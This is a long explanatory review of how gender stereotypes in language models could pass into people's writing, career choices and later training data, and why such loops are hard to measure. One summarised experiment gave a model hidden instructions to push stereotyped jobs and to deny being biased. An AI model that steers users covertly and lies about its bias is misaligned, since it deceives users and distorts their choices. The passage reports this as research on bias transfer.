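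Lists of real people raise a separate problem, because fame depends on who worked in a field decades ago and whose work received credit. When Plan International's researchers asked ChatGPT for ten famous computer scientists, eight were men, according to El Español. That is close to men's share of US software developers, but for this reason the list can't be mirroring the workforce in any useful sense. A teacher could fairly add more women to the list without implying anything false about today's workforce.

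Models may also teach differently depending on what they know about the pupil. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026) cites earlier research in which models explained the same topic differently depending on a student's race, gender or income. It also cites a study of group work in which GPT-4o cast male students as agentic leaders and female students as communal ones, even though their words were identical.

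Their own experiment examined feedback on 600 real student essays, on subjects such as driverless cars and the exploration of Venus. In one test, they swapped male and female words in the essays, such as "he" and "she", using a list of 192 word pairs. In another, they left the essays unchanged and told the model that the author was male or female, or gave no gender. They converted the feedback into embeddings to measure how far it had shifted. They also requested feedback twice on 300 unaltered essays to see how much it varied without any changes.

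All six models changed their feedback more when male words became female than when female words became male. Only the GPT and Llama models reacted to the author's stated gender. The researchers also read the feedback and found that it gave students more autonomy when the cues were male and was more controlling when the cues were female. For example, "You could explore another side of this argument" leaves the decision to the student, while "Add a counterargument here" does not.

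The word swaps changed the people in the essays, who need not share the writer's gender, so they don't directly test how a model treats girls. Some of the swapped words were occupations, so a few swaps may also have altered the argument. The swaps in each direction started from a different set of 300 essays, which could explain part of the imbalance. And the distance between two pieces of feedback doesn't show which is better, since a student with a weak essay might learn more from a direct instruction than from a polite suggestion.

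Du and colleagues cite evidence that teachers tend to pass on AI feedback with few changes, so a skew in it may reach students uncorrected. In a US survey they mention, one in four teachers had already used generative AI to assess students' work. It is less clear how such feedback might affect career choice. If a girl receives instructions for years while a boy receives suggestions, she might come to feel less capable, but the experiment measured only the models' feedback, not students' reactions.

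### From advice to choices

Children absorb ideas about ability long before they choose a career. Science in School's *Does language and consequently LLMs amplify gender stereotypes?* describes a 2017 study by Bian, Leslie and Cimpian, in which girls from the age of six became more likely to see boys than girls as "really, really smart" and began to avoid games meant for very smart children. If this belief can change what a six-year-old wants to play, it could plausibly affect which subjects she later chooses.

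The study doesn't show that a story or a chatbot's reply can produce the belief. By the age of six, children have spent years with parents, other children and television, so one generated text would add little. Avoiding a game is also very different from rejecting an occupation, especially since a teenager can weigh marks and pay.

Wording can change whom people picture in a role. Science in School also describes research with French-speaking participants in which a new gender-neutral form reduced male bias, and naming both the masculine and feminine forms reduced it more. A chatbot that lists careers in French therefore affects whom readers picture through the noun forms it uses as well as the jobs it lists. But readers who picture a woman as an engineer may still not want to become one, just as women's ratings of job advertisements were a poor guide to real applications.

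The best evidence that a short message can change behaviour comes from adults. Cullen (2025) reports two field experiments with over 3,100 job seekers in the US technology sector. Light encouragement to negotiate led more of them to try and raised their pay, and women responded more strongly than men. A large discount on negotiation coaching had no significant effect on how many tried.

That result suggests that a chatbot that encouraged men more than women could widen the pay gap, and one that encouraged everyone equally might narrow it. But the participants were already looking for jobs in technology, so the experiments provide little evidence about a 15-year-old choosing between nursing and engineering. They also tested whether encouragement affects negotiation, not whether a salary target of £26,000 leads to a worse outcome than one of £28,000.

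The audits of career advice did not track what students went on to choose. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of the advice depend on whether users follow it, and that finding out requires evidence on behaviour over time. EdCentral's *Report calls for better evidence on the use of AI* describes a review that makes a similar call for evidence on career guidance in general. Researchers have simulated the results of chatbots' financial advice from age 22 to 90, as MIT Sloan reports, but a simulation has to assume how people act on the advice.

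An experiment could test that assumption. Researchers could randomly assign students to a chatbot that receives their names and gender or to one that receives only their marks and interests, then record which courses the students enter. If girls with the same marks chose engineering equally often in both groups, giving the chatbot their gender probably did not steer them away from it, even if its suggestions looked stereotyped.

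## Whether people take on a model's stereotypes

Uptake is the step in a loop where a model's output influences people. It can range from copied wording to a lasting change of judgement. Suppose Maria's manager asks a chatbot to write a reference for her and keeps the phrase "supported her team". He has copied the chatbot's wording, but his opinion of her may not have changed. If he then rates her leadership lower than before, his judgement has changed. If he still rates it lower a month later, when he assesses her without the chatbot, the change has lasted.

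Copying a model's output is enough to sustain a feedback loop through text, but the output usually has to change someone's judgement to affect who enters an occupation. The effect needs to last only a few minutes if a recruiter is reading the model's advice while making a decision. Teenagers form their aspirations over years, so a brief effect on them would matter only if something kept renewing it.

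### Career plans written with a biased assistant

For *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a recent graduate. Each student received one of four short biographies describing two agentic experiences, such as winning a hackathon, and two communal ones, such as running wellness sessions. Every biography had a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. The students worked in a lab where they couldn't use other AI tools.

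Forty students wrote without AI. The rest used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with one of two sets of hidden instructions. For 41 students, the instructions told the model not to suggest stereotypical jobs. For the other 42, the instructions said that men are naturally driven and women naturally warm, and told the model to suggest male-stereotyped jobs for men and female-stereotyped jobs for women, and to deny being biased.

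The researchers counted an occupation as stereotyped if more than 60% of its US workers shared the graduate's gender. They also used software to measure the share of agentic sentences in each essay.

| Group | Essays with a stereotyped occupation | Agentic share, men | Agentic share, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased assistant | 71.4% | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 |
| No AI | 45.0% | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 |
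| Neutral assistant | 39.0% | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 |

Students who used the biased assistant wrote significantly less agentic essays about women than students in either of the other groups, while the essays about men did not differ significantly.

Only the difference between the biased and neutral groups (p = .004) meets the stricter threshold of .017 that the researchers give for three comparisons. The difference between the biased and no-AI groups (p = .024) misses it. The neutral and no-AI groups did not differ significantly on occupations (p = .656), so the experiment doesn't show that a neutral assistant makes people's suggestions less stereotyped. The neutral group's gap in agentic language was small almost entirely because its essays about men were less agentic, not because its essays about women were more so.

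The 45% for students without AI doesn't indicate strong stereotyping either. A student who suggested a male-dominated job for everyone, regardless of gender, would match the stereotype for every man and no woman, or about half the time. Students with the neutral assistant suggested male-dominated jobs almost equally often for men (62%) and women (60%).

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows that an assistant's skewed suggestions get into people's writing, but it doesn't show whether they changed anyone's mind. The researchers argue that the occupations reflect the students' own choices, because the students wrote the final text. But the graduates were imaginary and nothing depended on the advice, so a student could have accepted a suggestion without believing that it was the best job for that person.

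### Suggestions that oppose a stereotype

People accept some AI suggestions more readily than others. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) had 414 people write short stories, some with single-word suggestions like those on a phone keyboard. In each of those stories, the model's suggestions either always fit a stereotype, such as "he" for a doctor, or always contradicted it.

In some of the writing tasks, suggestions that opposed the stereotype led people to write significantly more stories that opposed it. But people overrode these suggestions much more often than those that fitted the stereotype, and stories that opposed the stereotype did not outnumber stereotyped ones in any task. The researchers expect more realistic corrections to have smaller effects, because a model that opposed every stereotype would be unusual.

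Because of this resistance, a balanced model can still lead to skewed text. Suppose it suggests "he" in 50 stories about doctors and "she" in another 50. If writers accept "he" 80% of the time and "she" 50% of the time, and otherwise switch to the other pronoun, they write about 65 male doctors and 35 female ones. These acceptance rates are invented to illustrate how writers' own stereotypes could enter later training data even if the model has none.

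People may even prefer stereotyped suggestions. Baumler and Daumé cite experiments in which participants preferred gender-biased recommendations of college majors and careers to corrected ones. One of these studies found a stronger preference among women. A company that tuned its career adviser to users' ratings could therefore make the advice more stereotyped without intending to.

*Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (Wambsganss, Su and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of students who wrote peer reviews with AI support, found no transfer of bias. According to Hossain and colleagues, neither the assistant's German suggestions nor the students' reviews showed significant gender bias. The study therefore doesn't show whether students resist biased suggestions, but it does suggest that some ordinary writing tools give users little gender bias to copy.

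### Judgements after people see a model's output

Researchers can ask people for their own views after they finish writing, to tell whether they changed their minds or only copied the AI. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. People whose AI assistant was biased for or against social media were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say that they held the same opinion.

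In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, so they couldn't copy it. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified sets as sad 65% of the time.

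Another 50 people then judged 300 sets, seeing the network's answer to each one after giving their own. They answered "sad" for about half of the sets before working with the network, and for 61% of the last 50 sets. The share did not rise when participants saw other people's answers instead of the network's. The network's answers had a weaker effect when the researchers said the answers came from a person, so the AI label seems to have contributed.

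The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3% tilt towards "sad", its own bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, its output was always "sad", because the more common answer is the best guess when the evidence doesn't help.

In a test closer to occupational skews, the same researchers then asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of the results, although men of all races were only 44.3% of US financial managers. One hundred people looked at sets of six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Half of them then saw 100 screens, each showing three of the generated images for 1.5 seconds, while the other half saw abstract patterns.

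After people saw the generated images and repeated the task, the share of their choices that were White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In the comparison group, it fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. Across all three racial groups, the share of women chosen by those who saw the images fell from 46.3% to 41.6%. Most US financial managers are women, so the images moved people's choices further from the occupation's actual makeup.

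Two experiments suggest that search results influence people's assumptions about who does a job. In one, reported in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 Americans mock Google image results for four little-known jobs, such as peruker, an old word for a wig maker. Beforehand, most participants assumed that these workers were men. They judged a woman likelier to do the job in 58% of answers after seeing equal numbers of men and women, but in only 31% after seeing nine men for every woman.

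Participants were also more likely to choose a woman over a man for the job after seeing the balanced results. The mostly male results did not significantly strengthen the assumption that the workers were men. In a second experiment with 137 people, mostly male results did strengthen that assumption, and results with 70% women made people more likely to picture a woman.

The jobs were unfamiliar, which probably made the effect larger than it would be for engineers or nurses, about whom people already have firm ideas. Participants had little other evidence about who does these jobs, so it was reasonable for them to rely on the images.

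Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, used better-known occupations. They had 423 US adults search Google for images of occupations, for text about them, or for unrelated things such as apples. After each search, participants rated how strongly they associated an occupation with women or men, on a scale from −1 (women) to 1 (men).

Regardless of which gender they favored, the associations were 0.06 stronger in the image group than in either of the others, and the text group did not differ from the group that searched for unrelated things. The difference was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after image searches. Ordinary text may affect beliefs less because it often leaves gender unstated. A chatbot's story that calls an engineer "he" does state gender, so the weak effect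 of news text may not apply to such stories.

### How long the effects last

Almost all of this evidence comes from tests in the same session as the exposure. Glickman and Sharot repeated the task right after showing the images of financial managers, and Vlasceanu and Amodio asked their questions right after the search results. Hossain and colleagues did not test the students again without the assistant.

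Only Guilbeault and colleagues tested participants after a longer delay. Three days after the searches, participants retook an Implicit Association Test that measured how readily they linked men with science and women with the liberal arts. Only the image group still showed a stronger association than the group that had searched for unrelated things. The researchers call these results suggestive, partly because the test scores were less stable across their studies than the direct ratings. They did not repeat the direct ratings after three days, so the experiment can't show whether people's stated beliefs had returned to normal.

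Some evidence from another setting suggests that a biased AI's influence can fade. Baumler and Daumé cite an experiment in which people decided how much to bid for rental houses with help from a biased AI. When the AI explained its suggestions, their bids became more biased against Black hosts, but the effect disappeared once the suggestions stopped. Baumler and Daumé also cite research in which examples that contradicted a stereotype changed people's implicit biases only briefly.

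If the effects fade, someone who uses a chatbot every day could still be under its influence most of the time. But that influence would depend on continued use, so a developer could remove much of it by correcting the model. A lasting change in beliefs would be harder to undo, because people would carry it into decisions and writing that don't involve AI.

### Whether people notice

People often don't notice a model's stereotypes, which they could otherwise discount. In the career-plan experiment, none of the 83 students with an assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions. Students with the biased assistant rated its influence on their choice of career at 3.50 out of 5, slightly below the 3.71 given by students with the neutral one. But each student saw only one biography and so, like most real users, couldn't compare the assistant's suggestions for women and men.

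In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of its influence. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, telling people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift.

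Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes experiments on issues including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Baumler and Daumé argue that stereotypes are often harder to change than opinions, so these experiments are better evidence that people overlook an AI's influence than of how much it would change their ideas about nurses or engineers.

In another of their experiments, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, with help from several algorithms. One was always correct, while another overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average. People thought the correct algorithm had influenced them more, but by the researchers' measures the two had equal influence. The correct one also made people's own estimates more accurate. A chatbot that gave the correct figure for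 women in engineering might similarly improve people's beliefs, at least about that figure.

### From strong bias to ordinary use

One way to compare these experiments is to calculate how far people moved from their usual answers towards the AI's. If people normally choose an option 40% of the time, the AI chooses it 80% of the time, and people who have seen the AI's output choose it 50% of the time, they have moved a quarter of the way. The table shows the results of this calculation for the published averages.

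| Measure | People without the AI | AI alone | People with or after the AI | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped occupation in career plans | 45.0% | 74.0% | 71.4% | 91% |
| Gap in agentic language in career plans | 0.117 | 0.343 | 0.242 | 55% |
| "Sad" answers, last 50 sets of faces | 49.9% | 65.3% | 61.4% | 75% |
| White men as financial managers | 32.4% | 85% | 38.2% | 11% |

These figures are rough, especially for the career plans, where each group had only about 40 students. Still, people seem to take on a model's stereotypes most when they write with the assistant open or when a task is so hard that they have little else to go on. The judgement about financial managers changed much less, even though people had just seen 100 screens of images of that occupation, which few people would see in a row outside an experiment.

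The career-plan result depends on a bias far stronger than an ordinary chatbot is likely to have. When the biased assistant wrote essays alone, its gap in agentic language was about 1.9 standard deviations. The gap was only about a quarter of a standard deviation in the reference letters that Wan and colleagues collected from early chatbots, and the test of GPT-5's letters found no significant gap. A company could produce a strong bias through hidden instructions, but few companies would have reason to write instructions like these.

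An ordinary assistant might make people's writing less stereotyped. The students without AI had a gap of about two thirds of a standard deviation, larger than the gap in the early chatbots' letters. If that estimate is right, writers who moved towards those chatbots' style would have narrowed their gap. But the estimate is imprecise, and in Wan and Chang's study, generated reviews of professors had a larger gender gap than reviews written by students. To predict how a model will affect people's writing, we need to know how stereotyped their writing would be without it.

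The images of financial managers are closer to ordinary use, because Glickman and Sharot did not tell Stable Diffusion to favour White men. They used an older version, but in Gupta and Brown's tests the newest version still showed fewer women than would be expected from US labour statistics. People who often see such images may come to picture more men in these jobs. Chatbots that write mostly about women could have the opposite effect.

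## How outputs return to training data

When a student keeps a chatbot's stereotyped suggestion in a career plan, the suggestion affects a later model only if it reaches that model's training data, directly or indirectly. The direct route is for people to publish text that a model wrote, or for developers to generate such text on purpose, and for a later model to train on it. Outputs can also reach training data indirectly, by changing who does a job, because people then write about the changed workforce.

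AI outputs posted online can return to training data within weeks. Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages that developers use for training text, published 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, or about one every six weeks. Text that developers generate specifically for training doesn't need to be posted online first.

The indirect route takes years. In the earlier worked model, mirroring took about 22 years to have its largest effect on women's share of jobs, and new writing about the workforce would be added to decades of older text. Nearly everything that returns between one AI model and the next will therefore come by the direct route. But changes on the indirect route are harder to undo, because a developer can delete text from a dataset but can't change who trained as an engineer.

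### How much of the web is AI-written

By the best current estimate, about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) bases this estimate on 5.1 million pages sampled from the 71 crawls, excluding pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. The share was near zero before 2022 and has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English.

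AI detectors sometimes flag human writing and sometimes miss AI writing, so the researchers measured both errors. They ran their main detector, Open Pangram, on pages from before 2022, when language models had written almost nothing online. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. On texts of known origin, it detected about 72% of the AI-written English texts but 36% of those in other languages. The researchers corrected the 24% estimate for these errors and also used a second detector on English pages. The correction is less reliable for other languages, because the test texts covered few of them and came from 2023-era models.

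Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same main detector and found a much lower share, 10% of English pages in July 2026. Their lack of correction for the detector's errors explains only part of the difference, because a detector with the error rates above would flag about 27% of pages if 32.8% were AI-written. They probably also used a stricter threshold, since they flagged only about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more AI text, so the true share is probably above 10%.

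AI text is more common among new pages. In a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and that these are not a random sample. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports a similar figure, about 35% of new websites by mid-2025. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the firm Graphite found that AI had produced about half of new English-language articles since early 2025, with little further growth.

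None of these studies counted pages about occupations. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of .com pages contain AI text, compared with 5.8% of .gov pages, so a company's job advertisement is probably more likely to be AI-written than a government page of labour statistics. But an AI-written page isn't necessarily skewed. The estimates also include pages that a person wrote and a model edited, and any skew in those pages may have come from the person, who may, for example, have chosen to make an engineer a man.

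### Filtering and deliberate generation

AI text could make up a much larger or smaller share of a model's training data than of the web. Developers typically remove duplicates, spam and text that looks low in quality, and they can give some sources more weight than others. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, those that other important sites link to, and on 27.5% of pages from the least central, so a developer who favoured well-linked sites would collect less AI text.

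A developer could also use a detector to filter out AI-written pages. If 328 of 1,000 English pages were AI-written, a filter with Open Pangram's error rates would remove about 236 of them, along with 30 of the 672 human-written pages. AI text would still make up 12.5% of the remaining pages. On bilingual pages, the filter would discard more than a quarter of the human writing.

A model's text is easier to recognise if its developer has watermarked it. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes how Google researchers watermarked their translation model's output because they worried about training on it later. This helps only with models whose developers add watermarks.

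Removing AI text from training data weakens the direct route whichever way the text is skewed. If chatbots' stories feature more female engineers than human writing does, removing those stories lowers the share of engineers in the training data who are female.

Developers who deliberately generate training text can choose its proportions. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) describes methods that constrain a generator to produce fair data from unfair real data. A developer could use this approach to create equal numbers of biographies of female and male engineers. Without such a constraint, the new text would carry over the generating model's skew.

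Models can also pass on a skew through their judgements. The developers of the first OLMo models tuned one version on AI-generated judgements of which answers were better. If the judging model rated stories about women higher, the tuned model could learn to write more of them, even if the training data included no stories written by the judging model.

### When retraining enlarges a skew

Taori and Hashimoto worked out when training on a model's own output makes a bias grow. In their example, a collection of photos shows women who work in healthcare, but not whether they are doctors or nurses. Two thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the likelier label will call every woman in new photos a nurse, so adding its labels to the training data increases the skew. The proportion stays the same if the model instead picks "nurse" two thirds of the time.

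The general condition concerns how closely a model's outputs match its training data. Let δ be the largest gap between the two, m the number of new human-made examples in each round of retraining, and k the number of new model-made ones. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the outputs never drift further from the original human data than

δ × (m + k)/m.

The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow as the dataset grows and that the new human examples keep their original proportions. Under those conditions, a steady supply of human text limits the drift no matter how many times developers retrain the model.

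A small example shows how the mixture matters. Suppose that 20% of the engineers in human-written text are women, and that every model writes about female engineers 4 percentage points less often than its training data does. The first model, trained only on human text, makes 16% of its engineers women. If the next training set is 75% human text and 25% output from that model, women are

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 16% = 19%

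of the engineers in it, so the second model makes 15% of its engineers women. The table shows where this ends if developers keep replacing the training set with the same mixture.

| Human text in each new training set | Women among engineers in the outputs, long run |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16% |
| 75% | 14.7% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 20% | 0% |
| None | 0%, reached by the fifth model |

When 75% of the training text is human-written, women's share ends up 5.3 points below the 20% in human writing. The first model accounts for 4 of those points, and retraining for the other 1.3. If the models matched their training data exactly, women's share would stay at 20% for any mixture of human and AI text. If developers kept all the old text and added new text to it, the outputs would move towards the same long-run figures much more slowly.

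People who write with an assistant can take on its stereotypes, so some of the text that counts as human could also drift. The example leaves this out by treating human text as independent of the models. The relevant human share is the text that models haven't influenced, which a detector can't measure.

Taori and Hashimoto trained a model on real photos to label activities and the people doing them. In photos of activities for which 60% to 80% of the people in the data were women, about 70% of the people were women, but the model initially labelled 90% of the people female. After 16 rounds of retraining, this share rose to 95% if the model had labelled half of the new photos, and to 97% if it had labelled four fifths. For activities in which most of the people were men, the labels became more male.

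These were image models that picked the most likely labels. Taori and Hashimoto also tested GPT-2 and found that its output was generally more stable when it sampled words at random than when it searched for the most likely text. They measured toxic and repetitive language, which may behave differently from occupational skews.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied the same problem over many generations of models and found that training on earlier models' outputs can make later models less accurate and less fair. Neither study tested whether language models' associations about occupations become more skewed.

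### Five rounds of generated biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this on a small scale in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 occupations. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the process five times.

After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between the person's occupation and a related one, such as physician for a nurse. The researchers compared its accuracy for women and men in each occupation, then combined the differences into one score, where zero means no gap.

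They tried two ways of generating biographies. In one, the model continued the opening words of a real biography, writing about half of each text. The gap rose from 13.2 points to 19.4 over the five rounds, but stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 when they retrained the model only on human biographies. By the end, the model recognised male nurses 43 points less often than female nurses, up from 9 points at the start.

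With the second method, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. The gap rose to 18.8 points in the second round, then fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, while the model became worse at recognising occupations overall. When the researchers instead started each round from a fresh copy of the model, the final gap was 17.9 points with the first method and 18.9 with the second.

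Results for single occupations were erratic. In one of the fresh-start runs, the gap for nurses was 49 points in the fourth round and 12 in the fifth. The overall rise is therefore better evidence than the figure for any one job.

The experiment shows that a gender gap in how a model handles occupations can grow when the model trains on its own writing. It is a poor guide to how fast this would happen in practice, because each round used only the latest generated biographies, with no new human ones and no filtering. It also measured whether the model recognised people's jobs, while the mixing example concerns how often a model writes about women in those jobs.

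### How post-training changes the return route

The model in that experiment went straight from training to testing, but a commercial chatbot goes through post-training before anyone uses it. Post-training can break the direct route, because a chatbot tuned to portray half of the engineers it writes about as women would keep doing so however skewed the text returning to its training data became.

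Post-training can also reverse the direction in which feedback shifts the share of women. In the mixing example, suppose post-training makes the share of women among each model's engineers 15 percentage points higher than in its training data, instead of 4 points lower. The first model makes 35% of its engineers women. With 75% human text, repeated retraining raises this to 40% in the long run, although the share in human writing is still 20%.

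A developer can't predict these effects by counting men and women in the tuning data, as Gadhia and colleagues found with OLMo 3. But post-training raised women's share in OLMo 3's stories while hardly changing how occupations ranked by that share, so returning text could still affect which jobs a later model treats as more female than others.

Post-training may also have little effect on some tasks. Chatbots that favour women in short stories still write mostly about men in film and podcast scripts. If people publish both, the stories and scripts would push later training data in opposite directions.

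### Whether anyone has traced a complete return

No study appears to have traced an occupational skew from one deployed model's public output into a later deployed model. Proskurina and colleagues followed a gap through successive models, but used the generated text only within their experiment. Visokay and colleagues measured AI text on the web, but did not examine its content about occupations. Thaler and colleagues traced skews from a collection of training text into the first OLMo models, which covers only the step from text to model.

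The shift towards women between the first OLMo base model and the OLMo 3 base model may have occurred because the newer training data included stories by chatbots that favoured female characters. Neither study of these models tested this explanation, and the studies used different prompts, which could account for the shift by themselves.

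## Why these loops are hard to measure

To prove that a complete loop exists, researchers would have to show that a model's outputs changed people's choices or writing, and that those changes affected a later model. Finding the same skew in a model and its successor isn't enough, because both could have learned it from the same human text.

An ideal experiment would start with two identical, isolated labour markets. People in one would use a chatbot with an occupational skew, and people in the other would use the same chatbot with the skew removed. Years later, researchers would compare who works as an engineer in each market, train a new model on each market's text, and compare what the new models write. If the original chatbots differed by 30 percentage points in how often they portrayed engineers as women, and the new models differed by 3, the loop would have reproduced a tenth of the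 original difference.

Nobody can run that experiment, but a loop that runs only through text is easier to test. A developer could train two models on the same collection of text, removing the pages an earlier model wrote from one copy, and compare how the two models write about occupations. This wouldn't require waiting for students to become engineers, but the developer would have to know which pages the earlier model wrote and pay for training twice.

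### Obstacles in a real labour market

A fair test needs a comparison group that AI outputs haven't reached, and such people are hard to find. A student who never asks a chatbot about careers may still have a teacher who plans lessons with one, or read job advertisements that recruiters wrote with one. People who avoid AI entirely probably also differ from its users in age, schooling and work.

Random assignment would deal with those differences, but it normally relies on one person's treatment not affecting anyone else. *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) notes that its framework makes this assumption. A feedback loop that runs through the workforce violates it. If a chatbot steers Maria into nursing, girls in the comparison group also grow up seeing one more female nurse and one fewer female engineer.

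The effects are also slow. In the earlier worked model, mirroring has its largest effect on women's share of an occupation after about 22 years, and ChatGPT has existed for less than four. Meanwhile, pay, schooling, childcare and hiring rules all affect who enters an occupation. Women's share of US accountants fell by about two points between 2011 and 2025, and for most of that time there were no popular chatbots. The worked model's effect after ten years is smaller than that two-point fall.

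Researchers would also need to know who used which model and what it wrote for them, but the companies that hold these records rarely share them. One exception is Freelancer.com, a marketplace for freelance work. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) uses data from its internal database, which showed whether an applicant had used the site's own AI tool to write a proposal and whom the employer hired. Even in these records, an applicant who pasted in text from ChatGPT would look the same as one who used no AI.

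Different models can also have opposite effects that cancel out. Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3 overrepresented women in most occupations, while other chatbots' film and podcast scripts overrepresented men. Suppose women would make up 40% of an occupation's entrants without AI. Half of the potential entrants use a model whose outputs feature 20% women, and the other half use one whose outputs feature 60%. If the outputs have a weight of 0.2, as in the worked model, women are 36% of entrants in the first half and 44% in the second. The overall share is still 40%, so a study that treated all AI users as one group would find no effect. If most people then switched to the same model, the overall share would move away from 40%.

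Developers may also replace a model long before its effects show up in labour statistics. In the screening audit, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while most later models favoured women. An employer that always used the newest model could have switched from one bias to the other within about a year, and ten years of its hiring records would reflect both.

### How many workers a study would need

The worked model gives an idea of the scale. After ten years, women hold 28.0% of the jobs if AI has no influence, and 26.7% if its outputs mirror the workforce. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of workers they need in each group is then roughly

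7.85 × (0.280 × 0.720 + 0.267 × 0.733) / 0.0132² ≈ 18,000.

The 7.85 comes from those two standards, the bracketed term reflects chance variation in women's share, and 0.0132 is the difference between the two shares before rounding. The same formula gives the other rows of the table.

| Years since the start | Women, no AI influence | Women, mirroring | Workers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
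| 1 | 21.0% | 20.8% | 650,000 |
| 5 | 24.5% | 23.7% | 41,000 |
| 10 | 28.0% | 26.7% | 18,000 |
| 22 | 33.5% | 31.9% | 12,000 |

These numbers are correct only if the comparison group has no exposure to AI. If AI influenced that group half as much as it influenced the exposed group, the ten-year study would need about 68,000 workers per group.

Researchers would probably also have to compare whole firms or regions, because people in the same workplace affect each other. This raises the required number of workers again, since colleagues are more alike than workers picked at random. If each firm has 100 workers and 5% of the variation in workers' gender is between firms, the number grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, to about 107,000 workers per group, in more than 1,000 firms.

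Counting only new entrants would be more efficient. In the worked model's first year, mirroring lowers women's share of entrants from 40% to 36%, and about 2,300 entrants per group would be enough to detect that. But if only one student in 20 enters the occupation, researchers would have to follow about 46,000 students per group. They would also learn only whether AI changes who enters, not whether the change affects a later model.

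### Bias tests that depend on the question

To trace a loop, researchers also need a reliable way to compare one model's skew with the next one's. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found that common tests of gender bias can give very different results when the wording changes.

One study tested which pronouns six open models used for people with particular physical attributes, such as long hair or a moustache. In one task, the model completed a sentence about the word that comes to mind when someone hears the attribute. Other versions turned the sentence into a question, asked for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a word, or did both.

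Gao and Kreiss measured how much probability moved between "he", "she" and "they" from one version to another. If a model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in one version and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in another, the shift is 0.4. For most models, the average shift was about 0.5. Mentioning gender generally had a larger effect than adding an instruction, although it had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

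Prompts that looked more like a bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. These shifts looked larger when the researchers counted the pronouns that models wrote rather than their probabilities, because a small change in probability can change which pronoun is most likely. Rewording two published bias tests to make gender more prominent changed the scores significantly and sometimes reversed them.

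The models Gao and Kreiss tested may have learned from their training text that people write differently when the subject is gender bias. Gao and Kreiss don't claim that the models detected that they were being tested. Some of the change may also be a sensible response, since asking for a gendered pronoun is different from asking for any word. The study did not test occupations, where the shifts could be larger or smaller.

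Still, the result is a reason for caution when comparing models over time. Suppose one test finds that a model calls 60% of engineers "he", and two years later a test with different wording finds 45% for its successor. The drop may come from a change in the model or only from the new wording. Gao and Kreiss recommend using many differently worded prompts and reporting the range of results. Repeating the same prompts for each new model would also help, but developers may improve a model's score on a well-known test without fixing the wider problem.

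A test can also miss the cue that matters, such as phrasing, which outweighed names in the study by Van Koevering and Field. They found that models encoded phrasing and names in almost the same places internally, and suggested that a model may treat a user's style as a sign of gender.

A model that passes a test may still hold the association. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) examined how several open models internally represented a user's expertise. A user's gender, race or social class could change that representation even when the models' answers showed no gap between groups. Altering the representation directly could change the models' behaviour. An association can't feed a loop unless it affects outputs, but it might do so in a task nobody has tested.

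### What each study design can identify

Since nobody can run the ideal experiment, researchers have to choose designs that each cover part of the loop.

| Design | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying separately estimated links | A rough size for the whole loop | Whether the links hold for the same people |
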